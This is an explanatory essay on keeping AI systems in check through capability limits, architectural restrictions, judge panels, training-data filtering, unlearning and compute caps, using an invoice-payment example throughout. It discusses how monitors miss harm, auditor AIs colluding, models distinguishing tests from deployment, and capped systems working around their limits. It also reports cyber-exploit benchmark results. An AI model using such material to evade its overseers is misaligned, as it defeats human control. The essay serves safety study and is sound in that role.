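# Capability limits, architectural restrictions and panels of judges as ways to keep AI in check, compared with the same methods applied to people

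## Three ways to keep an agent in check without trusting it

Capability limits restrict what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, architectural restrictions prevent some of its behaviour from affecting the outside world, and panels of judges must approve its work before it takes effect. These methods are meant to prevent harm without depending on the system having good aims. Governments, armies and companies used versions of them long before AI existed on people, whose motives are also hard to verify.

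The alternative is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend. Alignment would be better, since a system with the right aims would need little watching, but it is hard to tell whether a system has them.

### Wants and abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between the two approaches in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI far more capable than any person. Bostrom started from what economists call the principal-agent problem. In a summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher gives the example of someone who hires an agent to find a house. The client cannot see how many houses the agent really visited, and the agent mostly wants the fee. Shareholders have the same problem with their company's managers. They can pay the managers partly in shares, so that the managers want a high share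 price too. They can also oversee the managers, which restrains even those who still want something else.

Bostrom calls the first kind of remedy, when applied to AI, motivation selection, which means influencing what the system wants to do. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four kinds. Direct specification means writing down the system's goals or rules, and domesticity means giving it only modest goals. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out what to value. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already good and makes it more capable.

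Capability control restricts what the system can do, whatever it wants. Bostrom lists four methods here too. Boxing cuts the system's channels to the outside. Stunting gives it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of data. Tripwires shut it down when a test or detector finds something alarming. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Danaher finds incentive methods confusing because they seem to overlap with motivation selection, and the complaint is fair. Incentives don't change what the system wants, but they work only if the designer has guessed correctly what that is.

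Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, later divided the methods differently in *Option control*. An agent's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment, so changing either can remove an option. To forge a cheque, for example, a clerk needs both the skill to imitate the director's signature and access to the chequebook. Carlsmith also argues that people who work on alignment have paid too little attention to options, especially for systems of roughly human ability. Even someone who expects to need good motives eventually should care about options, because a system with few, unpromising routes to disaster needs less robust inhibitions than one with many easy routes.

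### Why a developer cannot simply look

Most AI systems that do office work are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean a huge amount of text. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting what comes next. When it gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its many simple processing units. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

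The result has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task. Post-training makes it more useful by training it on further examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter for harmful content.

No one writes a model's aims into it line by line. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that after enough trial and error the system is good at its task, but a developer who opens it up sees mostly a vast set of numbers. Researchers can decode parts of them. For the rest, developers have to judge the system by its behaviour, and a system that behaves well looks much like one that has learned to appear to behave well. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong,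 who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing has this weakness in practice as well as in theory.

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, which it uses to pursue a goal with little human oversight. Scaffolding is the software that connects the model to its tools. An agent can act on its own mistakes, often finishing before anyone could step in, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

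### The invoice desk

A company that pays thousands of invoices a month might use an AI agent at one branch and a human clerk at another. Each compares invoices with purchase orders and sends payments through the bank's software. Either can make an honest mistake, such as paying a bill twice, or fall for a forged letter saying that a supplier has changed banks. Either might also misuse the position. The clerk might steal, and the agent might approve doubtful invoices because its training rewarded it for emptying the queue. The company cannot read the clerk's mind or the agent's weights, so it looks for protection that works in all these cases.

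A **capability limit** makes or keeps a system unable to do certain things, or withholds abilities it has. The company could choose a model whose training text left out everything about breaking into computers, or one too weak to plan an elaborate fraud. It can limit the clerk in a similar way by never teaching them how to open supplier accounts, but it cannot choose a clerk's whole education or take back what the clerk already knows.

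An **architectural restriction** arranges the parts of a system so that some behaviour is impossible. The company might let the model read invoices and fill in a form, while a separate, simple program controls the connection to the bank and pays only accounts on an approved list that the model cannot edit. Even if a forged letter led the model to enter an unlisted account on the form, the program would not pay it, however clever the model was.

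The human version is the division of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes it in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Managers should consider separating the authority to approve transactions, the custody of assets and the bookkeeping. They should also restrict each computer user to the functions their job requires. A clerk under these rules may know how to commit fraud but lack the access needed for one of the steps.

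A **panel** is a group of judges whose approval the result needs. Each judge is a model or person that scores, approves or rejects another's work, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts on the same item. For example, when a payment exceeds $10,000, three other models each examine the invoice, the order and the proposed transfer, and the money is sent only if at least two approve. The clerk takes large payments to three managers under the same rule. Both the agent and the clerk keep all their abilities and can propose anything.

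The methods also fail in different ways. A restriction does not need anyone to recognise a bad payment, but it fails if the designer overlooked a route. Bostrom's example is a computer sealed in a room, which might still send radio signals by shuffling electrons inside its own processor. A panel can cope with a route that nobody foresaw, provided that the judges see the result in time and understand it. Following the researchers Greenblatt and Roger, Carlsmith calls it an auditing failure when the judges look at a bad action and do not see what is wrong with it, and a concentrated failure when they look at too few actions or look too late, as when three excellent judges review last month's payments and catch a theft after the money has gone.

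Some measures belong under two headings. Suppose the company wipes the agent's memory after every invoice. This is an architectural restriction, since the agent can no longer store a plan that runs over several weeks. It is also a capability limit, because the agent can't notice that it paid the same bill in March. Bostrom counts reduced memory as stunting. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, one reader lists memory, speed and information together as things to limit, and classes limits on output channels as boxing. A practical way to sort such cases is by what it would take to reverse them. A measure is a capability limit if someone would have to teach the system something, and an architectural restriction if reconnecting a part would be enough. By this test, wiping the memory is an architectural restriction. The company can recover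 much of the lost ability without undoing it, by letting the agent check a ledger that returns only yes or no to whether a given invoice number has been paid.

### Foolproof and useful

A check can make two kinds of error. A miss lets through something harmful, such as a fraudulent invoice, while a false alarm blocks something harmless, such as an honest supplier's invoice, and delays the payment.

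In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 20 are fraudulent. Each fraud would cost it $5,000, or $100,000 in all. The company adds a check that misses 10% of the fraudulent invoices and raises a false alarm on 2% of the honest ones. The check stops 18 frauds, saving $90,000. It also holds up about 200 honest invoices, which cost $40 each in staff time, or $8,000 in all, and it costs $10,000 to run. The company ends up $72,000 a month better off, though two frauds still go through.

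This check is useful but far from foolproof. A method is useful if it reduces risk by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, including false alarms and any work the system can no longer do. The check could catch just as much fraud and still not be useful. If false alarms rose from 2% to 25% of honest invoices, the staff time alone would cost about $100,000, and the company would be better off with no check.

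People who design controls for human staff do not try to make them foolproof. GAO tells managers to expect reasonable, not absolute, assurance, because people make errors, managers override controls and employees collude. It asks managers to weigh costs against benefits but does not accept cost alone as a reason to have no controls. In separate work, GAO estimated from 2018 to 2022 data that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, or 3% to 7% of its average obligations. These losses show that the controls on federal money are not foolproof, but judging whether they are useful would also require knowing how much fraud they stopped.

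The invoice calculation assumes that the company can survive the loss. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems taking control from people altogether. If even one such failure is unacceptable, a safety plan has to work on the first try and on every later one, so a 10% miss rate that is fine for invoices would offer very little reassurance. A method that halved the chance of such a disaster would still be well worth having, but it might not make the system safe enough to run.

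### Karnofsky's two hopes

Karnofsky's essay contains one of the clearest statements of why anyone would expect these methods to help with powerful AI. Two of its three main hopes are "limited AI" and "AI checks and balances". (The third is learning to read the numbers inside the model.)

Developers could limit an AI by leaving certain information out of its training, or by building a narrow system, such as one that can help with safety research but does not understand human psychology well enough to manipulate anybody. Karnofsky's category of limited AI also includes short-sighted systems, whose aims reach only a few hours ahead, and unambitious systems, whose aims are so easily satisfied that they give no reason to fight humanity. Under Bostrom's distinction, these last two limit what the system wants rather than what it can do, so a developer who relies on them has to trust that training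 produced the intended aims.

Under checks and balances, AI systems criticise each other's plans, look for security holes and audit each other at random. The auditor's rewards should differ from those of the system it audits. If one system earns rewards for answers that people rate highly, the other can earn them for showing that such an answer is misleading.

The two hopes support each other. If the judges have different limits, a powerful system that wants to deceive people must also deceive a variety of other systems, and coordinating with them is harder. Teams of limited systems can also do tasks that no member could do alone, although Karnofsky warns that such a team may be more dangerous than its members.

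Karnofsky acknowledges that this could fail. The auditors might keep quiet about the worst problems because doing so serves their own unintended aims, which is the collusion that GAO warns managers about. Or the argument between two AI systems might become too hard for a person to judge, much as an eight-year-old would struggle to tell which of two adults was lying.

Limited systems also have to compete with unlimited ones. Bostrom doubted that anyone could limit a system enough for safety and still have something worth using. Karnofsky is more hopeful, and guesses that developers will eventually build very powerful systems whose limits make them relatively safe, but he expects systems without the limits to become more powerful still. On this view, limited AI is a way to get through a dangerous period. It could do safety research, fix the vulnerabilities that a dangerous system would exploit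 and produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. *Superintelligence 13* similarly compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to a slowdown in AI research, which helps while people look for something better. But a system able to do safety research can probably also do research on making AI more powerful. Much then depends on which kind of research its owners ask for, and Karnofsky thinks it is very hard to predict how cautious they will be.

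## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

The most direct form of Karnofsky's limited AI is a system that never learned about a dangerous subject because its developer removed text on it before pre-training. Researchers call this data filtering.

Developers of biological models already leave dangerous knowledge out of training data. Evo 2 and ESM3-open learn from genetic and protein sequences rather than text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. Text is harder to filter, because a useful fact about viruses can appear in a textbook, a news story or a forum argument, and text training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents.

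### How a developer filters a training set

The developer first has to decide what the model should not know. Researchers don't want to work with recipes for weapons, so they use less dangerous knowledge as a substitute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose facts about virology, genetics and laboratory methods that are closely related to bioweapons research but fairly harmless in themselves. WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, tests for this knowledge.

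The documents must then be labelled. There are too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. A language model listed telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a plain word search looked for those terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checking and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that scores how likely each text is to be on the forbidden subject. Because it had so few documents to check, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

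Developers must then choose the score at which they remove a document. A low threshold misses few hazardous documents but raises many false alarms, each of which removes harmless text that the model could have learned from. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately favoured false alarms over misses. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main collection. A milder version used the classifier only for the last part of training, when developers add more specialised text, and this cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%.

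The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights). They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the filtered models, they used some of the remaining text twice to reach the same total as the unfiltered one.

Finally, the developer tests whether the model has lost the dangerous ability and kept related ones. The first is easy to mismeasure because a model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. A model that always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about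 as well as chance on that version, and they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning.

### Retraining and looking things up

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Earlier safeguards for these open-weight models, added after pre-training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. (A step is one adjustment of the weights on a batch of text.) O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on text about the forbidden subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and found that the models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. They reported a more than tenfold improvement over the best existing safeguards. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

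Still, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what each model was originally trained on, and the researchers concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands at little expense. They expect getting good text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would probably be harder to put together.

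The filter was far easier to defeat by giving a model the missing information. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could read the facts they hadn't learned in training. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up, stopped models from using the abstracts. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted several attacks better than either did alone. No combination held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the information.

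How much this matters depends on who looks up the information. A person who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that reads it for them, but an AI agent with a web browser can find the paper itself. If the company in the invoice example chose a model that knows nothing about hacking, that choice would help much more if the company also kept the agent off the open web, which is an architectural restriction. A developer could also make use of this weakness by keeping a model ignorant and opening a database of sensitive material only to trusted users, much as offices share secrets on a need-to-know basis.

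Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, so filtering out those documents removes it, whereas the model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, filtering is a form of capability control in Bostrom's sense and a poor way to shape a system's goals.

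### Filtering word by word

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped build. Its training documents were in English, but some quoted a line or two of French, and GPT-2 learned basic French from those lines. A document filter must either leave such lines in or remove a lot of English along with them.

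Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted to protect the related subject of biology. They began with an existing tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as references to health. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated even one, so that the filter could catch a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". This method is too slow for a full training set, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. It reads the text in both directions so that it can use context to distinguish, for example, "virus" in a medical article from "virus" in an article about computer security.

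The researchers tried two ways of dropping a labelled token. Masking keeps the token in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a blank marker.

The models ran from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtered models scored near chance on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam and from the US licensing exam. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology and had no measurable effect on less related subjects. On ordinary health questions, their correctness scores were at most a tenth of the unfiltered model's, and one filtered model's output included the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

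The best-known result is a compute slowdown of about 7,000 times for token removal, against about 30 for filtering whole documents. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of increasing size and noted how much computing each took and how well it predicted medical articles. These points form a curve. They then measured how well a filtered model predicted the same articles, and read off the curve how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. The slowdown is a ratio:

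slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The largest model trained with token removal was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because it relies on extending the curve past its last point. For models trained in this way, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest in the series took about 900 times as much as the smallest. A factor of 7,000 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. There is better evidence that the slowdown increases with model size, as it did for both kinds of filtering.

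Restoring the medical knowledge would not take 7,000 times the effort. In retraining tests at 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model treated by unlearning, and the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered documents but reported a tenfold advantage. Its stricter filtering may explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to avoid misses, while Rathi and Radford set their threshold to balance the two.

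When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in errors sharply reduced the slowdown. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also made the models worse at everything.

Token removal made models better at learning to refuse medical questions, though a developer might worry that a model ignorant of medicine could not recognise them. After training to refuse health questions, these models refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models with document filtering refused health questions and ordinary requests at similar rates. The filtered models had apparently learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is enough for a refusal but not for finer distinctions. They were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, for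 instance.

### Unlearning, and knowledge in a removable part

Filtering has to happen before training, and training a large model again from scratch is very expensive. Unlearning instead changes an existing model so that it loses chosen knowledge. One leading method, RMU, adjusts the model's weights until text on the chosen subject produces random internal activity, while other text produces much the same activity as before. The effect is strong at first but wears off quickly if the model is retrained.

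Shilov and colleagues measured how quickly a model can regain missing knowledge, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. A model trained without those articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to match one trained on the full dataset, which is more than half of what it had missed. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it needed 13 million, less than a tenth of the original amount, so unlearning seems to have left much of the knowledge in place.

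In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They planted the personal details of invented people in chosen weights, ran three unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. They scored how well each method targeted the planted weights, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. For email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best of the three scored 0.515. Judging by that model's answers alone, this method worked almost as well as one that was given the right weights in advance, but later training brought some of the addresses back. The method that was given the weights scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest addresses, although for phone and licence numbers it did no better than the best of the others.

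Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found no family of methods that leaves a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) links greater damage to models that store this knowledge mixed together with the knowledge being removed.

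Shilov and colleagues try to avoid these problems by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. They reserve a small part of every layer of the network for the forbidden subject. Training on an article labelled as biology adjusts only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Training on the remaining articles adjusts the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

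The method's main advantage is with text that the labels missed. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly adjusts that part too. The team tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter with the same gaps would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

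In training on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and it kept more of those related subjects. Undoing either one took 92 million tokens of retraining, and the method used about 5% or 6% more computing. Whether it counts as a capability limit or an architectural restriction depends on who has the deleted part, because a developer who kept a copy could reconnect it, while everyone else would have to teach the model biology. One training run can therefore produce a model with biology knowledge for trusted users and a version without it for the public.

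O'Brien and colleagues tried adding deliberately false biology to the training set to make their filtered models even more resistant, but found no clear gain. Training on the false documents often raised the models' scores. *DETER* (2026) takes up the related idea of using the excluded material itself during pre-training to make a model harder to retrain on that subject.

### How far small models and harmless subjects can be trusted

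These experiments use harmless subjects and models much smaller than the ones that leading companies sell. Both choices make the research safer. Using harmless subjects avoids publishing a dangerous collection, and a 254-million-parameter model could not help anyone plan an attack, whether or not its makers had filtered its training data. But these choices also make the results weak evidence about the strongest models.

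Truly dangerous material is probably rarer than biology is on Wikipedia, as Shilov and colleagues point out, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. A filter that misses ten documents may be good enough in a small experiment, but a much larger model might learn what it needs from those ten. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, but warn that it could reverse in models capable enough to learn from the few samples the filter misses.

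They also labelled the text with models far more capable than the ones they were training. A leading developer filtering text for its strongest model would have no stronger one to do the labelling.

The tests mostly measure what a model knows, through exam questions or how well it predicts text. Making a weapon also takes practical skill and a great deal of troubleshooting. A model that fails the exam would probably be of little help, so low scores are mildly reassuring. But a filter could remove the facts the exam tests and leave some more useful skill in place.

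Dangerous knowledge is also hard to leave out when it overlaps with useful knowledge. Medicine has much of its own vocabulary, and Rathi and Radford could remove it with little loss of biology knowledge. Attacking a computer system and defending one require much the same knowledge, most of which is also ordinary programming knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this overlap as another open question. Computer security is therefore a hard case for this method, and a company has tried something similar there on a leading model.

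### Claude Opus 5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. Its policy for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was simpler. The company intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks, according to the Opus 5 announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a blog. This is milder than data filtering, because a model can still learn about security from its pre-training data.

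The results depend on the stage of an attack. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes the skill of finding a weakness in software from that of developing an exploit, a working method of using the weakness to do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, compares the model on both skills with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, which SecurityWeek described as the company's most capable system. Anthropic ran these tests with safeguards off.

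| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 entry points into open-source software, with no hints about where the flaws are. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding something wrong, but it produced only 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. These counts are small, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but the Firefox test supports it with many more successes. In that test, the model starts from known crashes and has to build an exploit. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%.

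The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged an earlier version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks. It used simulated company and industrial networks in which the model has to chain many steps together. Opus 5 completed one simulation in 8 of 10 attempts. In a second, which no model had finished, it got one step further than any other model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The networks had no active defenders. They contained weaknesses that are common in real offices, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need a new exploit to get through them. The gap between the two models in Anthropic's exploit tests is real, but it did not make Opus 5 clearly safer in this setting.

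It is also hard to say how much of the gap comes from the training policy, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in many other respects. Comparing the models that Anthropic did not train for cyber work is more informative. Anthropic says that it did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for this work either. On ExploitBench, Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits, Opus 4.8 produced 2 and Opus 5 produced 99. These models differed widely in ability despite much the same restraint in training, and Anthropic attributes the rise to Opus 5 being more capable in general.

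The gap between Opus 5 and Anthropic's best model has widened with the release of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reports substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the same cyber tests. But by the summer of 2026, Opus 5 could already do far more than its predecessor, even without the special training.

### Whether reasoning can rebuild what was left out

A general objection to this approach is that a system that reasons well enough can work out the missing knowledge from what remains, so leaving things out only delays it. Opus 5 gives this objection some support, and the UK institute has seen the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that the institute, after testing that model, sees cyber ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently.

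Security is an unusually easy field in which to rebuild missing knowledge, though. A model that writes exploits can read the code it is attacking, make repeated attempts and see at once whether each one worked. General programming skill and plenty of practice can therefore make up for not having been taught about exploits. Much of biology is harder to rebuild. One WMDP-Bio question asks which mutations researchers observed when a flu virus spread in an animal experiment. A model could not work out the answer with certainty by reasoning alone. If it had not read the result, it would have to look it up or get access to a laboratory. Nor can reasoning reliably supply arbitrary facts such as a password or a supplier's account number.

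Leaving knowledge out should therefore work best for facts that someone has to observe, and worst for skills that a system can practise by itself. Many real tasks need both, so a missing fact could still hinder a system that has the skill. However, the evidence that leaving out facts works is weaker than it looks, because the filtered models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters and were not capable enough to work out the missing facts by reasoning.

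Rathi and Radford also argue that filtering helps even if stronger models can reconstruct the missing knowledge. A model that knows a dangerous procedure can recite it in a few lines, but one that has to work it out will need to reason at length. Today's models do much of that reasoning in writing, which gives a monitor many more chances to notice what the model is doing.

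## Capping a model's overall ability or holding part of it back

Data filtering removes one subject and leaves a model as strong as its developer can make it at everything else. A developer who doubts that anyone can list every dangerous subject might prefer a cap, which limits all of a model's abilities. Developers usually cap a model by making it smaller or using less computing power to train it. A developer can instead train the strongest model possible and withhold some of its abilities from most users.

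A cap makes a system worse at every task, including harmless ones, but nobody can misuse or steal an ability that the system never had. Withholding barely affects people who never ask for the withheld abilities, but those abilities still exist, and the developer can give them to anyone it chooses. The company in the invoice example would be using a cap if it bought a small model too weak to plan a fraud, and relying on withholding if it rented a much stronger model whose provider blocks requests about breaking into bank software.

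### The stunting dilemma

Bostrom's term for a cap of this kind is stunting, and *Superintelligence* is sceptical about it. Danaher's summary for IEET presents the argument as a dilemma, which rests on three premises:

1. A system stunted heavily enough to be safe would be just another piece of dumb software.
2. A system stunted too lightly could overcome its handicaps.
3. It is hard to find the right amount in advance, because people misjudge what a very capable system could do with limited means.

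A developer therefore cannot count on stunting to produce a system that is both safe and useful, though such a system may exist. Suppose that, on an invented scale, systems become useful at 30 and dangerous at 60. A developer who knew both numbers could aim for 45 and have plenty of room for error. But nobody knows them, so the developer has to guess, and systems might in fact become dangerous at 35. Rulers who weakened their armies for fear of a coup had to make a similar guess.

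To show how people misjudge a limit, Bostrom gives the example of a system allowed to process only facts about peptide chemistry. Even if the system could not infer everything that was left out, those facts might bear on other fields in ways its designers did not foresee.

The claim that a lightly stunted system could overcome its handicaps assumes that it would try, which is sensible for anyone who does not want to depend on the system's aims. A system on slow hardware might get access to faster machines, and one with little memory might keep notes elsewhere, so a cap may need an architectural restriction to enforce it.

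The claim that a safe system would be useless looks weaker than it did in 2014. Current models do much valuable work, and the evaluation group METR judged in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, mainly because their abilities were limited. Models have therefore been useful while that particular risk was low, though this may not last. A model too weak to take control from people can also still be strong enough to help someone attack a hospital.

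The dilemma also treats ability as a single quantity. *Superintelligence 13* asked readers whether it matters that a system has many abilities, each at its own level. One reader thought this makes stunting easier, because a developer can limit each skill separately. Another compared stunting an AI to drugging a person. A tranquilliser reliably slows the whole mind, but a stimulant taken to sharpen one faculty tends to disturb appetite and motivation too. If AI systems respond similarly, a cap on overall ability is easier to get right than a limit on selected skills. Unlearning fits the second reader's view because it often damages neighbouring knowledge, but token filtering removed medical knowledge with little damage to knowledge of biology.

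### Looking for the line by testing

A developer might not need to know in advance what level of ability is safe. It could build a series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last, test each one, and stop when the results become alarming. Bostrom calls such a test an ability tripwire, and warns that developers may lose patience with a tripwire that keeps interrupting their work.

Anthropic tests its models against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the company treated the model as able to help make known weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

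Mythos 5.2 came out in November. In one exercise, teams that included biologists used it on difficult research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model belonged below the threshold, but asked what result would have put it above and doubted that this method would catch a decisive change in advance. The scores rise a little with each model, and without a number fixed beforehand it is easy to decide each time that the rise was not quite enough, which is an example of Bostrom's third premise.

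### Useful work, and rivals without limits

Suppose a developer does find a safe level of ability. Karnofsky hoped that limited systems would do safety research. *Superintelligence 13* goes further and suggests that a controlled system might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one with good aims, if people interact with it in the right way.

This is most plausible for work that is hard to do and easy to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports, for example, that the models completed a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A simple program can check each step of a formal proof, so a mathematician can accept the result without trusting the model that wrote it. Only some safety research is this easy to check. A researcher can measure whether a new monitoring tool catches more planted faults, but no program can confirm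 a theory about why models deceive people.

Even a useful capped system might not help for long, because a less careful developer could build a stronger one. A developer that caps its own system bears all the disadvantages but shares the benefit with everyone, so if it expects its rivals to go ahead, it may decide that a cap would only change who builds the dangerous system. A political scientist in the same reading group complained about the other readers writing about what "we" should do. States compete, and agencies within one state keep secrets and fight over funding, so some will be less careful than others.

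The strength of this objection depends on how much a developer loses by capping its model. A developer with a long lead can give up some of it and stay ahead, and a limit that most customers never notice barely reduces sales. The objection is also a reason to apply the same cap to every developer by law.

### A legal ceiling on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common rule of thumb is:

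training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Compute is convenient to regulate because a developer can calculate it before training starts and inspectors can count chips. But it measures what goes into a model and only roughly predicts what the model can do.

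*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) proposes a ceiling on the computation used to train a model. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. Developers could still train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, under monitoring. The *Deep Ignorance* models would fall in this range, at about a fortieth of the ceiling. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for a year or more to reach the ceiling, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use.

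A fixed compute limit would allow more capable models as training methods improved. If researchers learned to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute, a limit of 10²⁴ would allow what used to take 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more powerful, but that restriction is much harder to verify than one on the use of chips. The competition objection also still applies, now to countries that refuse to join.

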